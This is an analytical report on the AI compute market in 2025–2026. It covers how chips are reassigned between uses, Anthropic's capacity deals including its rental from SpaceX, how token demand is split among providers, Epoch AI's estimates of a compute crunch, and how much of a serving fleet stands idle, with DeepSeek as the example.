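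Switching off the recommenders themselves would be far more expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising revenue was $63 billion at Meta, or about $685 million a day, and $82 billion at Google, or about $890 million a day. For comparison, OpenAI's entire revenue in late 2025 was $48 million a day. Google and Meta would lose only part of their advertising revenue, because simpler systems could still place advertisements, but even a small part would be a large sum.

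Renting more chips would usually be cheaper than taking them from the recommenders. Epoch's figures imply that Meta's recommenders use 830,000 H100e, which would cost just under $10 billion a year to rent at 2025 prices, or less than 5 per cent of Meta's annual advertising revenue. If Meta would lose more than that by shutting the recommenders down, it should leave them running and rent chips for its laboratory, provided enough are available. This may be one reason it signed so many contracts in 2025.

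Google has less freedom with the chips its cloud customers use. To take them back early, Google would have to break contracts or persuade customers to give them up, and this would make other customers doubt Google's reliability. Businesses that use Gemini through Google Cloud also have contracts, though Google has some choice about which version of the model it runs for them and how efficiently it runs it.

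If Google had kept serving all its Cloud customers at the end of 2025 and given every other chip to one project, the project would have had about 1.7 million H100e, or 11 per cent of the world's operating fleet. Meta owned less than half as many chips as Google but had no cloud customers, so it could have assigned its whole operating fleet, also about 1.7 million H100e. Either company would have had to shut down its recommendation systems to reach this total.

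With a year to prepare, the two companies could use new chips instead, as OpenAI did to expand its inference in 2025. Google's operating fleet grew from about 1 million to 3.4 million H100e during 2025, so it had far more new capacity to assign that year than it could have taken from existing work. Google's commitments to others limit how much of its new capacity it could use this way, and its backlog of cloud contracts almost doubled in the first three months of 2026.

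## How Anthropic enlarged its share in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, owned almost no chips and had no advertising business whose chips it could reassign, so to grow it had to sign contracts with other companies, several of them its competitors. At the end of 2025 it used about 1.19 million H100e, or 7 per cent of the 16 million operating worldwide. By November 2026 it had committed about $895 billion to chips and computing through 2045, according to *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* in The Indian Express.

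Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had to guess in 2024 and 2025 how many customers it would have in early 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the range of possible demand was so wide that a mistake was hard to avoid. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

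### Capacity promised and capacity running

In April 2026 Anthropic signed large new agreements with Amazon and Google, its main suppliers, and added CoreWeave to the companies it rents from. More agreements followed every few weeks. The table lists the largest ones whose terms are known. Most of the sums come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The power figures come from the investment site InterCapital, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), Kobie (2026) in *Reports*, and Axios.

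| Supplier | Chips | Sum | Power | When the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | $161 billion | about 3.5 GW | some in 2026, most from 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | $121 billion | not stated | from April 2026, until 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | up to $121 billion | over 0.3 GW at first | May to December 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | up to 5 GW | 1 GW planned for 2026, contract until 2036 |
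| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | at least $45 billion | not stated | from November 2026 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | up to $45 billion | 0.46 GW | in stages, contract until 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | $41 billion | not stated | in stages, contract until 2034 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | over $20 billion | up to 2 GW | from 2027 |

Little of this capacity was running in 2026. Anthropic signed for 14.8 gigawatts in the 11 months from October 2025, according to a tally by The Information cited in ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). Two people familiar with the company's plans told The Indian Express that Anthropic would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. It had about 1.4 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so the new agreements had probably added roughly 2 gigawatts by December, about a seventh of the total signed.

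*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. By November, Anthropic had committed $895 billion, but it expected to pay only $70 billion of that in the year from October 2026.

How much computing capacity 3.5 gigawatts can power depends on how new the chips are. It could power 3 million H100e at the efficiency of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, or about 4.5 million at the efficiency that outside forecasts imply for OpenAI a year later. By the end of 2026, the world's operating fleet was probably between 40 million H100e (assuming chips take three months to install) and 48 million (assuming the fleet tripled during the year). Anthropic's share would then be between 6 and 11 per cent.

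Anthropic's spending gives a second estimate. In the first quarter it spent about $3.4 billion on computing, or $1.30 an hour for each of 1.19 million H100e, which is close to the typical long-term price in 2025. In the third quarter it spent $9.9 billion, but $5 billion of this went on short-term rentals that cost much more, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If the long-term capacity still cost $1.30 an hour and the short-term capacity about $3, Anthropic used an average of 2.5 million H100e that quarter, or about 9 per cent of the chips then operating.

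Anthropic therefore probably doubled its fleet in nine months but raised its share of the world's chips by only about two percentage points, because the world's fleet was growing almost as fast. If Anthropic had added no chips after December 2025, its share would have fallen to about 4 per cent by August.

### Renting a competitor's data centre

SpaceX was the quickest supplier because its chips were already running. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis that SpaceXAI had built to develop its Grok models. Anthropic was to get more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month. Epoch AI estimates their capacity at about 300,000 H100e. That was equivalent to a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, almost half of SpaceXAI's, and about 2 per cent of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide.

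Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the price in its prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. The deal also covered part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the total in the final prospectus as about 325,000 GPUs. Techopedia reported that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, said the company would add GB200s at Colossus 2 during June. If all 105,000 additional GPUs were of that type, the whole rental came to about 560,000 H100e, at $3 an hour each.

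That was more than twice the typical long-term price in 2025, which helps explain why SpaceX was willing to supply a competitor. At the 2023 retail price of $30,000 each, 560,000 H100s would have cost $17 billion. A little more than a year's rent would pay for the chips, but not for the buildings or electricity.

SpaceX also had spare chips. Its prospectus describes the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", according to *Anthropic will pay xAI $1.25 billion per month for compute* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company did not need all of its capacity. The company was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

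The contract also made it easy for SpaceX to take the chips back. After the first three months, either side could end it with 90 days' notice, and Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. It could therefore help a competitor without giving up the chips for three years, though it would still lose them for at least about six months, which is a long time in AI development.

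By October the two companies had more than doubled the deal. Anthropic was to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The prospectuses do not give the number of chips. At $3 an hour per H100e, the payment would cover about 1.4 million H100e. At the $4.50 an hour that Google appears to be paying SpaceX, it would cover 940,000. The lower figure seems more likely, because in May SpaceX was planning for a total of about 1.7 million H100e at its two Colossus sites, and it needs some of those for Google and for Grok. Even at that figure, the rental would be nearly as large as Anthropic's entire fleet a year earlier.

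Renting out chips had become a large part of SpaceX's business. An unnamed customer supplied $5.03 billion of its third-quarter revenue, or 34.5 per cent, and Bloomberg later reported that the customer was Anthropic. Anthropic spent about the same amount, $5 billion, on short-term computing that quarter, which supports Bloomberg's report. SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the same quarter, mainly because of its AI business, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

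### How Anthropic limited its customers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became popular in 2025, and the company didn't have enough chips to meet the demand. It restricted what its customers could do, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4 in 2023. It limited free use of its products and raised the price of some of them, according to The Indian Express. Paying customers also had usage limits, which frustrated many of them in early 2026. Amodei acknowledged on 6 May that the sudden growth had caused "difficulties with compute".

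According to the technology site devtake, Anthropic doubled the rate limits on Claude Code when it rented Colossus 1. These limits cap how much a subscriber can use the tool in a given period. The site dates the change to the first quarter, but Anthropic did not announce the rental until May, so the change probably came then.

The limits partly reflected Anthropic's choice to use computing capacity for research. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most 27 per cent of its computing budget to serve paying customers and at most another 7 per cent to serve free users. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, up to 44 per cent had gone to paying customers. Anthropic says that it runs all its capacity as a single shared resource, but doesn't disclose how it divides that capacity.

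Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. If 27 per cent of that capacity served paying customers, they were using about 320,000 H100e. Adding all of Colossus 1, a single data centre, would have nearly doubled that. Anthropic chose to rent capacity from a competitor at a high price. It could have freed almost as much as Colossus 1 would add by moving two-fifths of its research capacity to customers, but this would have delayed its next models.

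Anthropic could afford to rent computing at high prices because customers paid much more than it cost to serve them. In the first half of the year, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on the computing and other direct costs of serving paying customers. A company with such a margin can outbid most other users of the same chips. But the high prices also hurt its finances. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing, up from 48 cents in the second, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

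### How far the leaders' share could grow

In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's chips. Each quadruples its capacity every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's capacity triples. Their joint share therefore grows by a third each year and reaches roughly 80 per cent in five years.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 per cent of the operating fleet at the end of 2025, so the illustration starts slightly too high. One year of growth at the illustration's rate would take them to 24 per cent. If OpenAI has 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, as outside forecasts suggest, and Anthropic has 3 to 4.5 million, their combined share will be between 21 and 29 per cent. The first year therefore fits the illustration, although OpenAI accounts for most of the growth.

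Later years would be much harder, because the leaders would need a rapidly growing share of each year's new chips. The table shows this share, calculated from Epoch's assumptions without accounting for retired chips.

| Year | Leaders' share at the end of the year | Share of that year's new chips they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

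Everyone else together can still expand their fleets 2.75-fold in the first year, but by only 28 per cent in the fifth. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese company would all have to accept this slowdown at the same time, or rent most of their new chips to the two leaders. Google and Amazon already rent chips to Anthropic and are among its largest suppliers. But Google and Meta also need chips for their advertising businesses and their own models.

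Epoch AI doesn't present the illustration as a forecast. It expects the leaders to grow more slowly, dominate the industry, or both within a few years. Once they use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as the world makes more. Continuing to quadruple would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

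### Power, labour and memory

Anthropic faced physical limits long before it reached such a share. Brown said in September 2026 that there was a huge shortage of the power and labour needed to meet demand for AI. In upstate New York, a company building a data centre for Anthropic had to compete for electricians with the owners of a new football stadium. The builder and Anthropic asked the local union for electricians from other regions, although this made the project more expensive.

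Anthropic also began to accept smaller sites. It first considered sites with at least 200 megawatts, which was less than it had wanted, and later sites with only 50. It would supplement their power with batteries and natural gas. In September it reportedly agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators (CNA, *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*). These could add about half to the 3.5 gigawatts it expected to have in 2026, but Anthropic would still need data centres and chips to use the power.

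The supply of components limits how quickly any buyer can grow. Micron had already sold more than 75 per cent of its output for the 2027 financial year, and AMD's chief executive said that demand exceeded supply, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. A contract protects a developer from this shortage only if its supplier can get the parts.

### Money, and contracts that suppliers can leave

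Anthropic had enough money for the first year of its commitments. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it raised another $107 billion, $26 billion of it from technology companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google's parent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Those four companies supply chips that Anthropic uses, so their investments helped a customer pay for their products.

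Anthropic is relying on further growth to pay for the later years of its computing agreements. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. It cannot cancel most of the agreements unless the supplier breaks them, so it would have to keep paying even if demand fell.

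Many suppliers also need to borrow before they can build. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments are under agreements that a party can end or that still depend on conditions, such as the supplier securing finance, a site or official approval. Nearly all of those payments fall after September 2027. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money, and most of the Lambda agreement can end if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its building in time. Borrowing was already expensive for such companies. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, and its chief executive said it would not pursue growth at any cost.

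Anthropic's dependence on competitors is a more immediate risk. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". To reduce this risk, Anthropic has begun leasing chips in data centres that other companies build and operate to its requirements. It expects this capacity to eventually replace the expensive short-term rentals.

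The replacements may come too late if SpaceX takes its chips back. Under the October terms, either side can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so Anthropic could lose part of the rented capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May. If Anthropic rents 0.9 to 1.4 million H100e out of a total of 3 to 4.5 million, it would lose between a fifth and almost half of its computing capacity.

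## How demand for AI output is divided among providers

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By the third quarter of 2026 it was $68 billion, while the company's fleet of chips had only about doubled. A provider can therefore win customers much faster than it can get chips.

How demand is divided affects how large a share of the world's chips one model could use. If demand stays split among several providers, no single model needs very many chips. But if customers quickly move to whichever model is best, its developer might be able to take over the chips that other providers had used to serve them.

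### What the published figures count

Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the company's total at more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. The total covers all of Google's products, including the summaries that Gemini writes for Search. Businesses and developers who connect their own software to Google's models were using 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of the total.

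Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 40 quadrillion tokens every three months. By that estimate, Google processes roughly a quarter of the world's tokens.

The figures for other providers measure different things. Comscore, an audience-measurement company, estimates how Americans divide their prompts among seven AI assistants (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Epoch AI's figure for Meta covers only Meta's own staff. The growth rate for OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use many companies' models, comes from *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*.

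| Provider | Figure | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | May 2026 | how large the models are |
| Google, businesses and developers | 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month | October 2026 | Search and the Gemini app |
| Google, Gemini app | over 1 billion monthly users | October 2026 | how much each person uses it |
| Google, Gemini app | 30% of US prompts | June 2026 | other countries, length of prompts |
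| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 50% of US prompts | June 2026 | other countries, length of prompts |
| Anthropic | revenue of $68 billion a year | third quarter of 2026 | free users, Anthropic's own use of Claude |
| Meta, own staff | 60 trillion tokens in a month | by May 2026 | everyone who uses Meta's products |
| OpenRouter | weekly tokens quadrupled | January to March 2026 | purchases made directly from providers |

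Use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is especially hard to count. Many of the best-known ones come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K2.6. These developers can count the tokens they sell, but not those that other companies produce with their models. OpenRouter's data covers some of this use but misses any company that runs a model on its own chips.

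Chinese companies owned only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Their share of tokens could still be larger, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and much of its use may take place on chips outside China.

### Why users, revenue and chips give different shares

In January 2026, ChatGPT received 70 per cent of American prompts in Comscore's estimates, although OpenAI used only about 11 per cent of the world's operating chips. Much of the difference exists because chips are also used for research, choosing advertisements and running software that no one sends a prompt to. But even among language-model providers, the number of users is a poor measure of demand, because usage varies widely from person to person. Someone who asks the Gemini app one question a month counts as a monthly user, while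 Meta's 85,000 employees used an average of about 23 million tokens each per day, together roughly half a per cent of Exponential View's world total.

Revenue depends on prices as well as use. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot charged $4 for a million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. If the two companies sold the same number of these tokens, OpenAI would receive 88 per cent of their combined revenue. Epoch guesses that OpenAI's costs are about half its prices and that Moonshot sells nearly at cost. If so, OpenAI would account for about 79 per cent of their combined spending on computing.

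Revenue also depends on how a company accounts for sales made through another company's cloud. Before 2026, when a customer spent $100 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI counted only its own $20 share as revenue. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and records the cloud company's share as an expense. Epoch AI estimates that such sales made up about $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025. A simple comparison of the two companies' 2025 revenue therefore understates how much people used OpenAI's models.

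### From tokens to chips

Models with more active parameters need more arithmetic for each token, so providers' shares of tokens can differ from their shares of computing. At two operations per parameter, a model with 300 billion active parameters needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations to generate 10 trillion tokens. A model with 30 billion active parameters can generate 100 trillion tokens with the same number of operations. If one provider ran the large model and another ran the small one, the small model would generate 91 per cent of the tokens, but each provider would do half of the arithmetic. At the efficiency that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's fleet in 2025, each provider would need about 290,000 H100e to do this in one day.

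Google's share of tokens may therefore be much larger than its share of the computing used to run language models worldwide, particularly if small models write most of its search summaries.

Token counts often combine the text a model reads with the text it writes. A model can read many input tokens at once, but it must write output one token at a time. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about a millisecond of arithmetic to read 8,000 tokens and half a millisecond to write 1,000. Each input token takes about a quarter as much arithmetic as an output token and requires far less data from memory. If Google's models read eight tokens for every one they write, its 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month include only about 360 trillion tokens of output.

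Caching reduces the computation needed for some input tokens even further. An agent that works on a program may send the same files to the model at every step, and the provider can store the results of processing those files and reuse them. If an agent takes 20 steps and sends the same 100,000 tokens each time, a provider that counts all input would record 2 million tokens, but with perfect caching its chips would process only 100,000. Epoch assumes that programmers' agents get 80 per cent of their input from such a cache.

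Long inputs have the opposite effect, because the model must take all the earlier text into account for each token it writes. The table gives Epoch's estimates of how much output the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6. The last column adds the input tokens for the same requests.

| Input and output per request | Output tokens a second | All tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
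| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

From the shortest requests to the longest, output falls by a factor of 40, but total tokens fall by less than a factor of three. When requests differ in length, a count of both input and output tokens is therefore a better guide to how many chips a provider needs, provided that most of the input is not cached.

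### Epoch AI's analysis of a compute crunch

*Is a compute crunch coming?*, by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla (May 2026), estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce, how many tokens people wanted, and how fast both numbers were growing. It appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's.

To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla supposed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second. For each rack of 72 chips, they calculated the time needed for arithmetic and the time needed to move data to and from memory. Operators can overlap these tasks by processing the input of new requests while the chips wait for data to write earlier answers, so that the total time is roughly that of the slower task. They also assumed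 that a small model drafts several tokens ahead for the large model to check all at once, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

With 8,000 tokens of input, the calculation gave more than 600,000 output tokens a second for a rack of GB200s. Real systems are slower, so Emberson and Sevilla adjusted the calculation to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The best fit assumed that the chips reach 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, with an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This reduced the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second. The adjusted figure is still an extrapolation, because the fastest of these tests used far fewer chips than a full rack.

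One analysis found that the world's total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and its total memory speed 4.1-fold. Because arithmetic speed would become the limit in the long run, the analysis projected that inference capacity for a model of fixed size would grow about 3.4-fold a year at every input length it covered.

Demand was harder to measure. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that Google's tokens and Exponential View's world total were both growing around tenfold a year. They also estimated how many tokens programmers would need if everyone who used AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple. They assumed that 47 per cent of the world's roughly 30 million programmers used AI every day, the share in a mid-2025 survey of developers. At Meta's rate of roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day, these daily users would need about 200 million tokens a second.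 At the highest rate that Apple reportedly allowed some engineers, they would need 4 billion a second. The Blackwell chips could supply even the higher figure if each request had 25,000 tokens of input, but only an eighth of it if each had 128,000.

The upper estimate is probably too high. It assumes that every programmer would spend Apple's daily limit of $300 at Kimi K2.6's low prices. The same budget would buy a fifth as many tokens at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Emberson and Sevilla also treated each request as separate, which leaves out much of what agents save through caching.

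The world total alone does not suggest a shortage. Exponential View's figure of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter is about 5 billion a second. If that includes input, as Google's total very likely does, it is only 3 to 8 per cent of what the Blackwell chips could process with Kimi K2.6. Yet Google, Anthropic and others were short of capacity. This is possible because many chips were doing other work, and many customers were using models that need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6.

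The evidence that demand was growing faster than supply is stronger, but tenfold growth seems too high for Google. Its own figures show growth of about sevenfold in the year to May 2026. The total doubled to 980 trillion tokens a month by July 2025, then grew at a rate of about fourfold a year until May. Traffic from businesses and developers grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October, from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Li later estimated that the world's capacity for agents' inference also grew 4.6-fold in a year.

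Google's growth understates the growth in demand, however, because a company can't process tokens for customers it has no chips to serve. Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained". A provider can process more tokens on the same chips by giving customers smaller models, so tokens served can grow faster than capacity even when customers who want the largest models can't get them.

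Emberson and Sevilla predicted that prices would rise for the most capable models, while ordinary users would move to smaller and cheaper ones. Some of this has happened. On 9 October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, removing their access to Flash and Pro. Four days later, it released Gemini 4 Argon, which was available only to paying consumers. Google gave no reason for the change to free accounts, and it may also have wanted to sell more subscriptions.

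Other companies gave up products or customers. OpenAI scrapped its video-generation model, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the makers of chips, networking gear and cooling equipment had invested far too little to keep up. Alderson, who writes a blog on software development, expects shortages to worsen through 2027 and ease in 2028, when many new chip factories are due to start production.

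### How fast customers move between providers

Comscore estimates that ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70 to 50 per cent between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 per cent. The combined share of the other five assistants rose from 13 to 20 per cent. Comscore did not disclose its sample size or margin of error, but changes this large are unlikely to be only noise. They show that a leading assistant can lose a large part of its share within five months.

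OpenAI didn't necessarily need fewer chips as a result. If Americans sent at least 40 per cent more prompts in June than in January, ChatGPT received at least as many as before. A company can lose share while use of its products grows, and then it has no spare chips for a competitor to take over. Some of the change may also come from people who started using Gemini but kept using ChatGPT.

Business demand can also shift quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Some of this growth came from new demand for programming tools, and it is unclear how much came from customers who left other providers.

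Anthropic couldn't get chips at the same pace, and its usage limits gave customers a reason to try other providers. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* reports that a leaked memo by Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing a "strategic misstep" that led to usage limits and poor reliability. Dresser wrote that OpenAI's larger capacity let it offer customers more. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but Amodei also acknowledged Anthropic's difficulties with computing. A chip shortage thus slows the rate at which customers switch to a popular model, because service gets worse when too many arrive at once.

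Few individual customers are large enough to change a provider's share much. Over 375 of Google Cloud's customers each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the year to May 2026, but Google's products process a trillion tokens in about a quarter of an hour at the May rate. Even Meta's staff, at 60 trillion tokens a month, used only about 2 per cent as many as Google processed. A provider's share can therefore change quickly only if many customers move at around the same time.

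When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the chips went to a company that had gained customers, but SpaceX had chips to spare and was willing to help a competitor. If OpenAI lost customers, it could use the chips that had served them for research, so the companies that gained those customers might not get the chips.

Even if chips always followed customers, a model that won every customer of OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini would have only about 2.4 million H100e, or 15 per cent of the 16 million operating worldwide. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 870,000 H100e to serve its users. Anthropic used perhaps 400,000, if it divided its chips among uses as it did its computing budget in early 2026. Google used 600,000 to serve Gemini's business customers, and another 490,000 to serve consumers if they accounted for half of the chips that Gemini for consumers shared with DeepMind's research.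 Any larger share would have to come from chips used for research, advertising systems or smaller providers, or from new chips.

A provider can move its own customers to a new model much faster, because it already controls the chips. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Pichai said that developers' use of Gemini 4 Argon grew three and a half times as fast in its first week as their use of Gemini 3 had, despite limited capacity. Some of these developers were probably already using older Gemini models, so Google could serve them by running the new model on the same chips in place of the old one.

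An open-weight model could spread in a similar way across many companies' chips, since each owner can install it without getting capacity from anyone else. Bogaart and colleagues report that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Customers who can accept that delay can switch to an open-weight model if a leading provider raises its prices or limits their use. But they have several open-weight models to choose from. The most demanding customers, whose agents use the most tokens, also have the strongest reasons to pay for the best closed model.

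Over a year or more, a popular provider can use its revenue to buy a larger share of new chips. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the roughly 30 per cent rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026. Even so, Anthropic's share of the world's operating chips rose by only about two percentage points while its revenue grew more than sevenfold.

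## How much of a serving fleet stands idle

A company that serves a model needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some of them are idle at quieter times. These would be the easiest chips for another model to use, because no customer would have to wait. The number of idle chips depends on how much demand changes over the day and on whether the company already uses its spare chips for other work. The best public evidence on both comes from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

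### DeepSeek's serving day

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's account of one day of its service. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, DeepSeek's two main models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, together used at most 278 nodes at a time and 226.75 on average. Each node is a server with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. The peak was 2,224 chips and the average was 1,814, or 82 per cent of the peak.

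DeepSeek used the other 18 per cent for research and training. It ran the models on all its nodes during the busy daytime hours and moved some of the nodes to this other work at night, which freed an average of 410 chips over the whole day. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), so the freed capacity was equal to a fifth of that cluster.

Nearly all of the idle capacity was available at night. If DeepSeek used all 278 nodes for 16 hours a day, for example, it would have averaged about 124 nodes during the other eight, leaving more than half of the fleet free for research.

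DeepSeek could have afforded to leave these chips idle. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the chips that served customers cost $87,072 for the day, and the freed ones would have cost another $19,680. If DeepSeek had charged R1's price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) explains that actual revenue was lower because V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. Still, a company with high margins can make money without filling every quiet hour. DeepSeek may have filled them because American export controls made it hard to buy more chips.

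The account covers a small fleet on one day. OpenAI used about 400 times that fleet's capacity to serve its users at the end of 2025.

### Three measures of use

"Utilization" can mean the share of chips that have a task, the share of the time that those chips are busy, or the arithmetic they do while busy as a fraction of the maximum. Suppose a company assigns 80 of its 100 chips to a chatbot. Each of the 80 works on requests for 12 hours a day, and during those hours it does a fifth of the arithmetic it could do at full speed. The three measures are then 80, 50 and 20 per cent. Multiplying them gives 8 per cent, the share of the fleet's possible arithmetic that the company gets.

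Another user could have the 20 unassigned chips all day, and the other 80 for the 12 hours they are free, if the company knows when those hours will come. While the 80 chips are busy, they may have no room for other work, so the remaining 92 per cent may not all be available.

Even training, which is steadier than serving, uses far less than the hardware's full capacity. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) estimates that training servers run 80 per cent of the time on average. While they run, well-optimised models achieve 35 to 45 per cent of the arithmetic the hardware could do, so overall they use 28 to 36 per cent of its capacity. The institute expects lower figures for inference, because users' requests vary in number and length.

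Judging by its token counts, DeepSeek's chips did about 10 per cent of the arithmetic they could have done that day. Its V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025). DeepSeek could reuse stored results for 342 billion of the input tokens, which left 434 billion tokens to process. Each model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so the day's work took roughly 3.2 × 10²² operations. At full 8-bit speed, 1,814 H800s could have done 3.1 × 10²³. The share they achieved may be somewhat higher than 10 per cent, because this calculation leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to the earlier text.

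DeepSeek's *open infra index* lists 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens a second for each node. At those speeds, reading the day's input would take about 95 nodes and writing the output about 131. The total almost equals the reported average of 226.75 nodes, which suggests that DeepSeek gave the two jobs to separate nodes. By the same rough calculation, the nodes that read input ran at 15 per cent of their maximum arithmetic speed, and those that wrote output ran at 7 per cent.

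These results fall within the range of 5 to 30 per cent that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace. Epoch chose that range partly by estimating R1's utilization, so these results don't independently confirm it.

### Why a chip at 10 per cent can be full

A chip generating output spends most of its time reading from memory. Suppose it needs 20 milliseconds to read everything for the next token of every answer, and 2 milliseconds for the arithmetic, which it can do while it reads. Its arithmetic units are then busy 10 per cent of the time. If the company loads a second model of the same size, the chip must read that model's parameters too, so a round of tokens for both models takes 40 milliseconds and every customer's answer arrives at half the speed.

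A GPU can also run out of memory. One with 80 gigabytes can hold at most two models of 14 billion parameters at the usual 16-bit precision, which leaves little room for the stored record of each user's text. Long inputs make these records larger, so they take up more memory and use more memory bandwidth.

Extra requests for the model already on the chip add much less work, because they all share each reading of the parameters. A model that a company already serves can therefore use the gaps in the company's fleet more easily than a new model can. It needs no loading time and no space for a second set of parameters, although each extra copy still needs memory for its text.

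### Peaks, bursts and reserves

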